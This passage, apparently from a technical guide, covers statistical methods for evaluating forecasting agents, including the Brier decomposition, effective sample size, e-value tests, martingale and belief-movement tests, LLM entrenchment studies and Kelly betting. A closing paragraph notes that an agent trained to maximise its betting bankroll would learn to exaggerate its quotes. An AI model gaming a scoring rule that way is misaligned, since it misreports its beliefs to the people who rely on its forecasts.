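The weighted Brier score of the rounded quotes is then

Σ w_i (f_i − x_i)² = b(1 − b) + Σ W_k (f_k − o_k)² − Σ W_k (o_k − b)²,

or uncertainty plus miscalibration minus discrimination. To see why, note that x² = x when x is 0 or 1. The squared errors in a bin therefore add up to W_k(f_k − o_k)² + W_k·o_k(1 − o_k), and the second parts of all the bins add up to b(1 − b) − Σ W_k(o_k − b)².

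The identity holds for any weights, but the miscalibration term is only meaningful if the weights don't depend on the outcome. The ACE weights depend on it when questions can resolve early. The table shows the decomposition for the perfect forecaster in the two-day example, with the ACE weights and with weights based on the scheduled length, rescaled to sum to 1.

| Weights based on | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
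|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days actually open | 0.230 | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.220 |
| Scheduled length | 0.205 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.199 |

The ACE weights exaggerate how often the events given 36% on day 1 happen. This gives the perfect forecaster a positive miscalibration term and raises discrimination by making the two bins look further apart than they are.

### Four forecasting systems in the ACE tournament

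Merkle and Hartman applied their method to four competing systems that each gave a daily forecast on the same 76 questions. The questions were open for 118 days on average, so each system made 8,968 forecasts. The scores are on the doubled scale.

| System | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.353 | 0.198 | 0.607 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.149 | 0.597 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.138 | 0.573 |
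| 4 | 0.349 | 0.136 | 0.553 |

System 2 had the best score, but Systems 3 and 4 were better calibrated. System 4 was the best calibrated but came third overall because it was the worst at separating events that happened from those that didn't. System 1 was the best at separating them but still came last. Since miscalibration is easier to fix than poor separation, System 1 might have been the most promising system to develop further.

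A similar split appears among language models. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model with different proper scores as the reward. The copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score (0.1648, against 0.1653 for the copy trained on the log score), but its calibration error was higher than the log-score copy's (0.057 against 0.043).

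The discrimination figures for ACE are so high partly because of how Merkle and Hartman handled questions with different kinds of answers. About 70% of the questions had two possible answers, and the rest had three to five. "Answer A" means something different in questions about elections, epidemics and stock prices, so they shuffled the order of the answers 100 times and averaged the results. They also added empty answers with a probability of zero so that every question had the same number of answers.

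Shuffling changes what counts as discrimination. Suppose 90% of a set of yes/no questions resolve NO and a forecaster always says 10%. With the original labels, uncertainty is 0.09 and discrimination is zero, since the forecaster gives every question the same probability. After shuffling, half of the quotes are 10% and half are 90%, half of the listed answers come true, uncertainty is 0.25 and discrimination is 0.16. The Brier score is 0.09 either way, but the forecaster now gets credit for knowing that YES is rare. If YES always means that something has changed, an evaluator can avoid this by keeping the original labels.

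The published intervals for the comparison between Systems 2 and 3 also account for less uncertainty than they seem to. System 2's advantage in discrimination has a 90% interval of 0.003 to 0.050. This interval comes from reshuffling the answers, which leaves every Brier score unchanged, so it measures only how much the labelling matters. We can't infer from it whether System 2 would still be ahead on another 76 questions.

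### How much evidence is in 8,968 forecasts

Quotes on the same question share an outcome, so their scores are correlated. Suppose each question has m quotes, each quote's score has variance σ², and the scores of any two quotes on the same question have correlation r. The average score on one question then has the variance

σ² (1 + (m − 1)r) / m.

With independent quotes it would be σ²/m. The factor 1 + (m − 1)r is what survey researchers call the design effect, a term that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values in language models' answers, traces to the statistician Kish. Dividing the number of quotes N by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent quotes that would be equally informative:

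N / (1 + (m − 1)r).

For the ACE data, N is 8,968 and m is 118.

| Correlation r | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8,968 |
| 0.1 | 706 |
| 0.5 | 151 |
| 0.9 | 84 |
| 1 | 76 |

A correlation of just 0.1 among the forecasts reduces the effective sample size by more than 90%. At a correlation of 0.9, a frequency near 50% has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 points for 8,968 independent forecasts.

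The correlation depends on how much the quotes change. For a perfect forecaster, the gaps x − p at two times have a correlation of √(v₂/v₁), where v₁ and v₂ are the average values of p(1 − p) at the earlier and later time. If a forecaster says 50% and later either 5% or 95%, the correlation is √(0.0475/0.25), or 0.44, so the later quote adds evidence. If the forecaster instead repeats 50% every day for a month, the correlation is 1 and the repeated quotes add no evidence.

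*The Calibration-Leverage Tradeoff in Exactly Solvable Win-Probability Models* (2026), a study of cricket forecasts, notes that about 120 balls in an innings share one result, and concludes that treating them as independent understates the uncertainty by a factor of roughly √120, or 11. That factor is the upper limit, reached at r = 1, and the true one will usually be smaller because win probabilities change a lot during an innings.

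The formula is also only an approximation when the correlations or the number of quotes per question vary. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) compares the formula with direct resampling on a dataset of 25,028 rows from 500 questions. The formula gave an effective sample size of 812, and resampling gave about 1,290. Both are far below 25,028, so using either would prevent the worst error, which is treating every row as independent.

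Effective sample size also depends on how the data are used. In *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2024) simulated a simplified version of American football with known win probabilities. They trained a model to predict the winner from the score, time and field position, using 4,101 games with 56 plays each. Because all the plays in a game share one outcome, the data were about as useful as half as many plays with independent outcomes. This loss is much smaller than the formula implies for an average score, because different plays give the model information about different situations. An evaluator who wants one calibration figure for an agent doesn't get that benefit.

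### Resampling whole questions

The bootstrap is a practical way to find the uncertainty without estimating r. The evaluator draws J questions at random from the original J, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator keeps the whole forecast path and outcome for each drawn question and recalculates the score or curve. After repeating this a few thousand times, the evaluator takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

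Resampling individual quotes rather than whole paths would produce intervals that are far too narrow. Turtel and colleagues, for example, had five forecasts from each model on each of 965 questions, or 4,825 per model, and kept each set of five together in their 2,000 resamples. The software library *evalci* (2026) offers the same kind of resampling for repeated answers by language models.

To compare two agents, the evaluator should draw the same questions for both and record the difference between their scores on each draw, so that question difficulty largely cancels out.

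If every question has equal weight, the standard error of the average score can be calculated without resampling, by dividing the standard deviation of the J question averages by √J. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a more general version, the clustered standard error, which adjusts to how correlated the scores within each group are. If they are perfectly correlated, each group counts as one observation, and if they are uncorrelated, the result is the ordinary standard error.

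Neither method works well with few questions. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 groups for clustered standard errors, and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) likewise finds that intervals based on the normal distribution fail on small sets of grouped questions, and favours a Bayesian model that includes the grouping. The strength of the evidence in each bin of a calibration curve depends on how many questions contribute to it, so thousands of quotes in the 90% bin are weak evidence if they come from twelve questions.

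### News that affects several questions

Resampling by question treats different questions as independent, but a surprise ceasefire could settle questions about troop movements, oil prices and a summit within a day. An agent that misjudged the ceasefire would be wrong on all of them, and resampling by question would count that one misjudgment as several independent errors.

If each question belongs to a single story, the evaluator can resample stories instead, but many questions belong to more than one. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner have a similar problem in sport, because each game involves two teams and each team plays many games. They draw each season's teams at random with replacement, and weight each game by the number of times one team was drawn multiplied by the number of times the other was.

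An evaluator could tag each forecasting question with two topics and do the same. If "Iran" were drawn twice and "oil" once, a question on Iranian oil exports would count twice in that resample, and if "oil" were not drawn, the question would be left out. The method assumes that questions with no topic in common are independent, so it would not account for a shock that affects everything at once, such as a pandemic.

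### Why perfect forecasters show a calibration error

Calibration error also tends to be overestimated in small samples, because chance alone produces gaps between quotes and frequencies. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 70% on 20 independent questions, the share that resolve YES will differ from 70% by an average of eight percentage points. Calibration error uses the absolute value of each gap, so gaps in different bins can't cancel, and the total is above zero even though the true error is zero. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) adds that the size of the overestimate can differ between models, which can distort comparisons.

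The miscalibration term in Murphy's decomposition has the same fault. A bin of n independent quotes at p adds an expected p(1 − p)/n to the squared gap. With N quotes in all, the total overestimate is

Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k) / N.

For ten bins centred on 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, the numerator is 1.675. With 8,968 independent quotes, the overestimate would be 0.0002, which is negligible. But if those quotes came from 76 questions that each stayed in one bin throughout, the right divisor would be 76 and the overestimate would be 0.022, more than three times the miscalibration that early resolution produced in the two-day example. Discrimination is too high by nearly the same amount, so the Brier score remains correct.

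*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* corrects the calibration error by subtracting an estimate of its bias, though it describes the method as a heuristic. *T-Cal* (2022) shows that a calibration test can fail without such a correction, because the uncorrected error may not track the true miscalibration.

With one quote per question, an evaluator can also simulate a perfectly calibrated forecaster by drawing each outcome at random with the quoted probability. Repeating this many times shows how large a calibration error to expect from chance. This simulation doesn't work for pooled quotes, because a question quoted at 50% and later at 90% has only one outcome, which can't be drawn with both probabilities.

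Resampling questions doesn't remove the overestimate of calibration error either. The resampled frequencies scatter around the observed ones, which already scatter around the true ones, so the calibration error in a resample tends to be even higher.

### Testing while results come in

Forecasting questions resolve one at a time, so an evaluator can test the results every week and stop as soon as one agent is significantly ahead. This makes ordinary significance tests unreliable, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated two equally good forecasters with 600 forecasts each. A test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate had a 12% rate when the evaluator could also stop after 150, 300 or 450 forecasts, and the rate rose to 15% with more chances to stop.

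Their alternative uses e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. It works like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the hypothesis. If the evaluator keeps reinvesting the winnings and the hypothesis is true, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check as often as they like and reject the hypothesis at the 5% level once the total reaches $20.

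Suppose the hypothesis is that agent C forecasts at least as well as agent D by the Brier score. On one question, C forecasts 60% and D forecasts 80%. D has the better expected score only if the true probability is above the midpoint, 70%. If the evaluator bets as though D were right, the payout is 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 for YES and 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 for NO. At a true probability of 70%, the expected payout is exactly 1. If D is right on every such question, the product of the payouts would typically take about 116 questions to reach 20.

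The same approach can test an agent's calibration. If the evaluator suspects that events quoted at 90% really happen 80% of the time, a bet on that suspicion multiplies the stake by 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 when the event happens and by 0.2/0.1 = 2 when it doesn't. If the suspicion is correct, about 67 independent questions would typically be enough to detect the miscalibration.

In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) develop tests of this kind for forecasts of quantities such as rainfall. They point out that waiting to test can also hide a fault. If a weather model's forecasts are too high for six months and too low for the next six, the errors may cancel in a test at the end of the year, whereas a running test could detect the first fault before the later errors offset it.

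If a revised forecast has 30 quotes on one question, they are all bets on the same outcome, so multiplying their payouts would count that outcome 30 times. An average of e-values is also an e-value, so an evaluator can instead average the daily payouts over the question's scheduled length, entering 1 for any days after an early resolution, and then multiply the averages across independent questions.

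Multiplying the payouts is more complicated when questions overlap and their outcomes are related, because the agent gives its next forecast before the last outcome is known. For forecasts made every day about events three days ahead, Henzi and Ziegel split the forecasts into three series, one for days 1, 4, 7 and so on, one starting on day 2 and one starting on day 3. They multiply the payouts within each series and average the three results. This keeps the guarantee against false alarms but makes real differences harder to detect.

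Rejecting the hypothesis doesn't show how large the difference is. In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) construct a confidence sequence, a running interval for the average difference in scores that has a 95% chance of containing the true value at all times simultaneously. They also test which forecaster is better on average, whereas Henzi and Ziegel test the hypothesis that one forecaster is at least as good at every point in time, so rejecting it shows only that the other was sometimes better.

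Choe and Ramdas compared the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight with betting odds on 25,165 baseball games, using one forecast per game from each. The odds were more accurate on average, but the interval for the difference in accuracy consistently excluded zero only after about 10,000 games. Part of the delay arises because these methods allow the results to be checked at any time, which gives them less power than a test with a fixed sample size. Choe and Ramdas describe finding a tight confidence sequence for forecasts that overlap in time as an open problem.

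## Judging the revisions themselves

Calibration curves and average scores ignore the order of the forecasts in a path, so they can miss faults that show only in that order. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) gives the example of two people who forecast the home team's chances at the start of each quarter of a basketball game.

| Forecaster | 1st quarter | 2nd quarter | 3rd quarter | 4th quarter |
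|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 80% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Alice | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |

The home team wins. Each forecaster said 80% twice and 50% twice, so both have an average Brier score of 0.145 and the same log score. But Bob abandoned his opening forecast and later returned to it, while Alice changed her mind once and reached 80% a quarter before he did.

Scoring each quarter separately would at least show that Bob did better in the first and Alice in the third. *Efficient probability sequences* (Regnier, 2014) constructs two forecasting systems that score the same even when each period is scored separately. Each system gives an early and a later forecast for every event. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 events.

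| Early quote | Later quote | System 1: events (of which YES) | System 2: events (of which YES) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 200 (160) | 120 (120) |
| 60% | 20% | 100 (20) | 180 (60) |
| 40% | 80% | 234 (187) | 314 (227) |
| 40% | 20% | 466 (93) | 386 (53) |

Both systems are calibrated at both times, and both have a Brier score of 0.240 for the early quotes and 0.160 for the later ones. Any other score would also be the same for both, however the evaluator weighted the two times. But System 2's later quotes leave out some of the information in its early ones. When its quote moves from 60% to 80%, the event always happens, but when it moves from 40% to 80%, the event happens only 72% of the time. Someone who used both quotes could improve the later Brier score from 0.160 to 0.149. System 1's early quotes add no information to its later ones.

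System 2's revisions are also predictable. After an early quote of 60%, its later quotes average 44%, so anyone who knows its record can expect a 16-point drop. System 1's later quotes average 60% after the same early quote.

### Why sound revisions are unpredictable

Let K_t be everything the forecaster knows at time t, and let p_t be the true probability of YES given K_t. If the forecaster forgets nothing, K_t₊₁ includes all of K_t, and the law of iterated expectations gives

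E[p_t₊₁ | K_t] = E[ E[x | K_t₊₁] | K_t ] = E[x | K_t] = p_t.

A series of forecasts has the martingale property when each forecast equals the average of the possible next forecasts, weighted by their probability. An agent that says 60% today but expects to say 70% tomorrow already has reason to say 70%.

Rises and falls don't have to be equally common for the property to hold. In the ten-day example, where an event has a 5% chance of happening each day, a perfect forecaster gives 40.1% on the first morning. There is a 95% chance that the event doesn't happen that day and the forecast falls to 37.0%, and a 5% chance that it does happen and the forecast jumps to 100%, so the average change is zero.

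An evaluator therefore has to count the jump to 100% or 0% at resolution as a revision. Without the questions that resolved on day 1, only falls of about three points would remain, and the perfect forecaster would seem to always start too high. With the jumps included, each revision should average zero by itself, so the evaluator doesn't have to wait for every question to resolve, which is useful when questions stay open for years.

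### Belief movement

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the martingale property into a test of whether a forecaster changes its mind too much or too little. Belief movement is the sum of the squared changes along a path. They compare it with the fall in p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a quote of 50% and zero once the answer is known. For a revision from p to p′, the difference between the two is

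(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The forecaster knows 2p − 1 before making the revision, and p − p′ averages zero by the martingale property, so the right-hand side averages zero too. Adding up all the revisions to resolution, when nothing remains uncertain, gives

expected belief movement = p₀(1 − p₀),

where p₀ is the opening quote. It doesn't matter whether the news arrives in one burst or a hundred pieces.

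Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with the chance that two coin tosses both come up heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero, for a movement of 0.0625. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 100% or 0%, for a movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

Squaring the changes is essential because a forecaster who learned the answer in many tiny steps up and down could have almost any total of absolute changes while updating correctly.

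### One path proves little

Suppose two agents start at 50% on a question that resolves YES. A perfect forecaster's movement from there would average 0.25.

| Agent | Quotes, ending with the outcome | Belief movement |
|---|---|---|
| Overreacting | 50%, 80%, 40%, 75%, 35%, 85%, 100% | 0.805 |
| Sluggish | 50%, 55%, 60%, 65%, 70%, 75%, 100% | 0.075 |

The first agent moved more than three times as much as the average and the second less than a third as much, but either could be a perfect forecaster on an unusual question. Because movement can't be negative, if its average is 0.25, it can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff to about 2.07 with a more complicated proof, and their numerical work suggests that the true value is about 1.31. The first agent's movement of 0.805 is well below that.

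Even a perfect forecaster can produce a single path with arbitrarily little movement. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. With 100 days left and a 50% chance that he avoids a gaffe throughout, a perfect forecaster raises its forecast by less than one percentage point each day that passes without one. If he wins, the total movement is about 0.003, and an evaluator who saw only this path would think the forecaster far too slow to update. If he makes a gaffe, the forecast falls to zero. Movement on these paths averages about 0.5, so the average over all paths is 0.25.

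The same applies to agents A and B from the earlier example. A's climb from 60% to YES has a movement of 0.093, against an expected 0.24. B's single jump from 80% to YES has a movement of 0.04, against an expected 0.16. Both movements are low partly because both agents already favoured the correct answer.

### Averages over many questions

The averages are more informative. Suppose every question starts at 50%, and then one piece of news raises the right probability to 70% or lowers it to 30%, equally often. The table shows the average results for four agents that respond differently to the news.

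| Quote after good / bad news | Movement at the news | Movement at resolution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% (correct) | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 90% / 10% (overreacts) | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 60% / 40% (moves half as far as it should) | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 50% / 50% (ignores the news) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The movement at resolution is also the Brier score of the forecast made after the news. The agent that overreacts and the one that ignores the news get equally bad Brier scores. Their belief movement differs, so a developer can use it to tell which fault to fix.

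The table also shows that the test detects overreaction much better than underreaction. If the agent moves half as far as it should, its total falls short by only 0.02, the largest shortfall that underreaction can cause here. Ignoring the news altogether causes no shortfall.

To test real forecasts, Augenblick and Rabin average the difference between movement and the fall in p(1 − p) over all revisions, then check whether the average is further from zero than chance would explain. They recommend a total movement of at least 3, which takes about 12 resolved questions if a perfect forecaster starts each one at 50%. They also report the ratio of total movement to the total fall in p(1 − p), which should be close to 1.

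Frequent revision is less of a problem for this test than for a calibration curve. Thirty forecasts on one question share an outcome, but if the forecaster is perfect, the differences for the thirty revisions are uncorrelated, so each can add evidence. News that affects several questions still makes their revisions correlated. An evaluator can allow for that by resampling whole stories.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than there should have been. People whose forecasts moved too much on one event tended to have the same problem on others, which suggests a stable trait. Forecasts from a baseball algorithm on the website FanGraphs had slightly too little movement. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair were close to the expected ratio after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes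 that looked like trading noise.

### Why ignorance passes

An agent that never changes its forecast has no revisions to predict and no belief movement before resolution. Including the jump at resolution doesn't necessarily reveal that its forecasts are wrong. If it always forecasts 50%, the jump adds 0.25 to the movement whatever happens, and p(1 − p) also falls by 0.25. The agent would therefore pass the belief-movement test even on events that happen only 5% of the time, although a calibration curve would show the error.

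An agent that always forecasts the true base rate, like a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains every second day, would pass both the calibration and movement tests. Only its discrimination and Brier score would show that its forecasts contain no information about individual questions.

As Augenblick and Rabin point out, a forecaster who misses some of the news but interprets the rest correctly also passes the martingale test. This is sometimes an advantage, because an evaluator can still use the test when recording the current forecast once a day instead of every revision, and an agent that checks the news weekly doesn't fail merely for being slow. But the test measures only how well an agent used the information it had, so an agent with very little information can pass.

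### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use a regression to test whether a language model's present belief predicts its next revision:

revision = a + M × prior belief + error.

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be zero. A positive slope, which He and colleagues call entrenchment, means high beliefs tend to rise further, or at least rise more than low ones. A negative slope means high beliefs tend to fall relative to low ones, as they would if the model had overreacted to earlier evidence and then corrected for it.

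Excess belief movement measures almost the same thing as the regression slope, but with the opposite sign, since it is positive when quotes tend to return towards 50%. The slope also fails to detect some errors. If an agent raises every quote by five points at each revision, the slope is zero because the intercept a absorbs the constant drift. An evaluator should therefore check the average revision as well as the slope.

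He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which are now far from the most capable. One of the tasks used forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. A separate language model read each stage of the reasoning and estimated the probability that the tested model seemed to assign to YES. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope relating each change in belief to the belief before it was positive for all six models under all three kinds of prompt, and statistically significant in 15 of the 18 cases. The average slope was 0.037, which means a belief of 80% would gain about 2.2 points more than a belief of 20% at each step of reasoning.

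The average slope across the six models was 0.031 without special instructions, 0.018 with a prompt to think critically and 0.062 with a prompt to stick to the opening view. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, none of the 18 slopes was significant and 12 were negative. Entrenchment was stronger outside forecasting, where the average slope for step-by-step reasoning was 0.103 on contested opinions and 0.086 on whether a conference would accept a paper.

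Set-ups with slopes further from zero also had worse Brier scores on the forecasting questions. The fitted score was slightly better than the 0.25 a constant 50% forecast would get when the slope was near zero, and worse than that when the slope was 0.04. He et al. describe the link as causal, but they compared set-ups, some of which told the model to defend its first opinion. That instruction could reduce accuracy in several ways at once.

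The positive slopes have another possible explanation. A model's text may reveal its forecast gradually, so that someone reading the first few lines would guess 70% even though the final answer will be 80%. If early text generally understates how far the forecast is from 50%, the slope will be positive even if the forecast never changed. The judge's estimates agreed fairly well with those of people and other models, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, since they would all be reading the same understated text.

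### Thinking longer and reading the news

He and colleagues measured revisions within a single bout of reasoning. The models received no new articles between their first and last beliefs, so the results don't show how they respond to news. A model that sticks to its first estimate while reasoning might still overreact to new information.

A model's beliefs can drift without new evidence. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its previous answers in view. They calculated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave each option. The average belief shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the model started with five answers it had produced independently.

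Someone evaluating an agent that follows the news could mistake the effect of extra reasoning for a response to the news. For example, the agent might make its first forecast after a brief look at a question and its second after a long analysis, which may account for part of the revision. The evaluator can reduce this problem by having the agent do the same amount of reasoning each time and using only the final forecast from each session. The evaluator could also rerun the agent on yesterday's articles and compare its answer with the one it gives today.

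Models can also overreact when new evidence arrives. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose chemistry and biology experiments in batches and see the results after each batch. Another model used their reasoning to estimate their beliefs about which ingredients belonged to the best candidate. In every dataset where the researchers measured beliefs, the models overreacted to the results, and their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch as after later ones.

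Choosing a catalyst is very different from forecasting an election, so agents that follow the news need a separate test. *FutureSim* lets agents revise their forecasts daily as news arrives, so researchers can check directly whether they anchor on earlier forecasts.

### How sampling noise looks like overreaction

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose each new forecast is the right probability plus independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation s. This noise raises the expected Brier score by s². If s is 0.05, or five percentage points, the increase is 0.0025, which an evaluator would hardly notice.

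Noise raises belief movement much more. Each revision replaces one random error with another, and the squared difference between two independent errors averages 2s², or 0.005. An agent that makes a new forecast every day for three months makes about 90 revisions, so noise adds about 0.45 to its movement. A perfect forecaster's movement averages at most 0.25, so this agent would appear to overreact even if it interpreted every article correctly.

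The calculation assumes that the noise stays at five points throughout, which is plausible if the forecasts stay near the middle of the range. Forecasts close to 0% or 100% leave less room for error. Augenblick and Rabin simulated a forecaster with 20 pieces of evidence and about five points of noise at 50%. Its movement was only 8% too high, because its beliefs soon became extreme.

Noise also pushes the Martingale Score down. A quote that is too high by chance will probably be followed by a lower one, so high quotes tend to fall and low ones to rise. For a perfect forecaster whose true probabilities have a variance V, the slope becomes

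−s² / (V + s²).

If the true probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 points, V is 0.04 and the slope is −0.059. That is enough to hide the average entrenchment that He and colleagues found, since a true slope of 0.037 would appear as about −0.024. Their result was positive despite any such noise, so independent errors by the judge can't explain it.

Akke and colleagues propose a correction for each test. For the slope, they use the quote before the prior one:

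corrected slope = Cov(revision, earlier quote) / Cov(prior quote, earlier quote).

If an agent's successive forecasts are 52%, 57% and 55%, the revision is the fall from 57% to 55%, the prior quote is 57% and the earlier quote is 52%. Noise in the 57% causes the bias because it affects both the prior quote and the revision. Using the earlier quote removes the bias because the noise in the 52% affects neither of them.

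They estimate the noise in belief movement from pairs of consecutive revisions. A chance error in the middle quote raises one revision and lowers the next by the same amount, so the product of the two averages −s² for an otherwise perfect forecaster. They multiply the average product by −2 to estimate the 2s² to subtract from each revision's movement. If the estimate is negative, they subtract nothing.

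Both corrections were checked on 300 simulated runs of a perfectly rational agent with noisy readings. The slope went from −0.035 to 0.002 and the excess movement per step from 0.024 to −0.001, and neither corrected figure differed significantly from zero. The real models still showed overreaction after the corrections.

The correction for movement may remove too much. An agent that overreacts to a headline and reverses itself the next day also produces consecutive revisions in opposite directions, and the formula would treat them as noise. An evaluator can measure an AI agent's noise directly by running the agent twice on the same articles. Half the average squared difference between the two forecasts estimates the noise variance, s².

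Developers can also reduce the noise by averaging several answers. Averaging ten independent answers a day would cut the extra movement over 90 revisions from 0.45 to 0.045. Whether the original noise counts as irrational depends partly on the definition. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that random changes in what someone believes are a fault worth detecting, whereas errors in recording the belief are not. Both have the same effect on someone relying on an AI agent's published quotes, because the number changes when nothing has happened.

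### Hurricane forecasts and the direction of successive revisions

A forecaster that takes in news slowly will tend to revise in the same direction several times. Regnier proves that if a system makes full use of its earlier forecasts, the product of one revision and the next should average zero. An evaluator can test this by regressing each revision on the previous one. A positive slope suggests that the forecaster is taking in news slowly, while a negative slope suggests noise or overreaction that it later corrects.

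This catches a fault that the belief-movement test can miss. If an agent moves from 50% to 60% and then to 70% in response to a single article, its second revision is predictable. The belief-movement test is weak here because it gives little weight to revisions that start near 50% and none to those that start at exactly 50%.

Regnier gives a real example from Hurricane Sandy in 2012. On five successive days, the US National Hurricane Center gave the chance of winds above 34 knots in New York City during the 24 hours from 8 a.m. on October 29 as 14%, 31%, 42%, 80% and 92%. The winds did exceed 34 knots. Every revision was upward, which looks sluggish, but the belief movement was 0.206 against an expected 0.120, which looks like overreaction. The forecasts for the preceding 24 hours were 6%, 6%, 11% and 4%, and the winds stayed below the threshold. The movement for that sequence was 0.009 against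 an expected 0.056. Two sequences from one storm can't show which of these patterns is typical.

Regnier (2018), in *Probability Forecasts Made at Multiple Lead Times*, applied tests of this kind to the Hurricane Center's wind forecasts and to statistical election forecasts. She found evidence that both sets of forecasts could be made more accurate using information they already included.

These tests work only if the event stays the same. During Sandy, the forecast for the period starting two days ahead went from 6% to 42% and then to below 1% on successive days, but each number was for a different day. Similarly, an agent that answers "will there be a ceasefire within the next 30 days?" every morning has a new deadline each time, so its answers can change predictably without any fault.

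### Letting forecasters bet against each other

Beuoy's method compares forecasters by having them bet against each other whenever they disagree. They set their stakes by the Kelly criterion, which maximises the expected logarithm of the bettor's wealth. For example, Bob and Alice start with $50 each. Before the game, Bob gives the home team an 80% chance of winning and Alice gives it 50%. Their bets match at a price of 65 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the home team wins.

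The rule has each forecaster hold, for each outcome,

current bankroll × own probability / market probability.

Bob will therefore have 50 × 0.80/0.65 = $61.54 if the home team wins and 50 × 0.20/0.35 = $28.57 if it loses. After the first quarter he lowers his forecast to 50%. They now agree on 50%, and at that price his position is worth $45.05, the average of the two amounts. Later rounds work the same way, with each bankroll valued at the latest price.

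| Start of | Bob | Alice | Market price | Bob's bankroll | Alice's bankroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st quarter | 80% | 50% | 65% | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 2nd quarter | 50% | 50% | 50% | $45.05 | $54.95 |
| 3rd quarter | 50% | 80% | 66% | $45.05 | $54.95 |
| 4th quarter | 80% | 80% | 80% | $40.55 | $59.45 |

Bob loses $9.45 because both times they disagreed, he later moved to Alice's number. They end in agreement, which cancels all outstanding bets, so Bob would have lost the same amount if the home team had lost. The formula is also Bayes' rule if a bankroll stands for the probability that a forecaster's model is right. For Alice, that probability has risen from 50% to 59%.

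The method handles bursts of revisions better than an average over submitted quotes does. Two forecasters who nearly agree bet very little, so twenty revisions of half a point hardly change the result. The method also produces a running comparison before the outcome is known. But one game can't show that Alice is the better forecaster, since her opening 50% may have been lucky.

Beuoy tested the method on a simulated game similar to volleyball, won by the first team to reach 100 points with a two-point lead. One model used the true chance of winning each point, and the other had a fault. Each fault was tested over 10,000 games, and the table shows how often each method ranked the correct model first after a single game.

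| Fault in the wrong model | Betting | Average log score | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 10% weight to the last ten points | 96.0% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| Uses a variable with no predictive value | 74.4% | 57.6% | 58.3% |
| Assumes 53% per point when the truth is 50% | 55.1% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| Assumes 50% per point when the truth is 53% | 76.3% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

Betting worked best against models that changed their forecasts for no good reason. Such a model buys at a high price after raising its forecast, then sells for less after lowering it. A rival with steadier forecasts makes money each time.

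The comparison in the last two rows is less informative than it seems. A model that assumes 53% per point always gives Team A a better chance than one that assumes 50%, so it has the better Brier score exactly when Team A wins. The Brier figures in these rows are therefore just the share of games whose final result favoured the correct model. When the true chance is 53% per point, that share is about 80%, because Team A wins about 80% of games. Betting depends less on the final result, so it favours the correct model more often in one row and less often in the other.

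Betting did better than the other methods over repeated games. Beuoy compared 110 combinations of right and wrong chances per point, carrying each model's bankroll from one game to the next. After five games, betting was the most accurate method in 98 combinations and tied in one. After 50 games, it was the most accurate in 61 and tied in 47, and another method was more accurate in the other two. These simulations always include one model that is exactly right, but real comparisons between AI agents never will.

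Unlike the martingale tests, betting can expose an ignorant forecaster, because an agent that always forecasts 50% will lose money to a better-informed one. But betting can't detect a fault that all the agents share. If they all overreact equally to the same headline, they have no disagreement to bet on.

The bankroll isn't a proper score either, since a forecaster's own quote affects the price. Suppose Bob believes 80%, Alice quotes 50%, and they bet only once before the result. An honest quote would give Bob an expected bankroll of $54.95, but quoting 83% would give him $55.00. The gain is tiny, but an AI agent trained to maximise its bankroll would learn to exaggerate.

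## What human forecasting tournaments show

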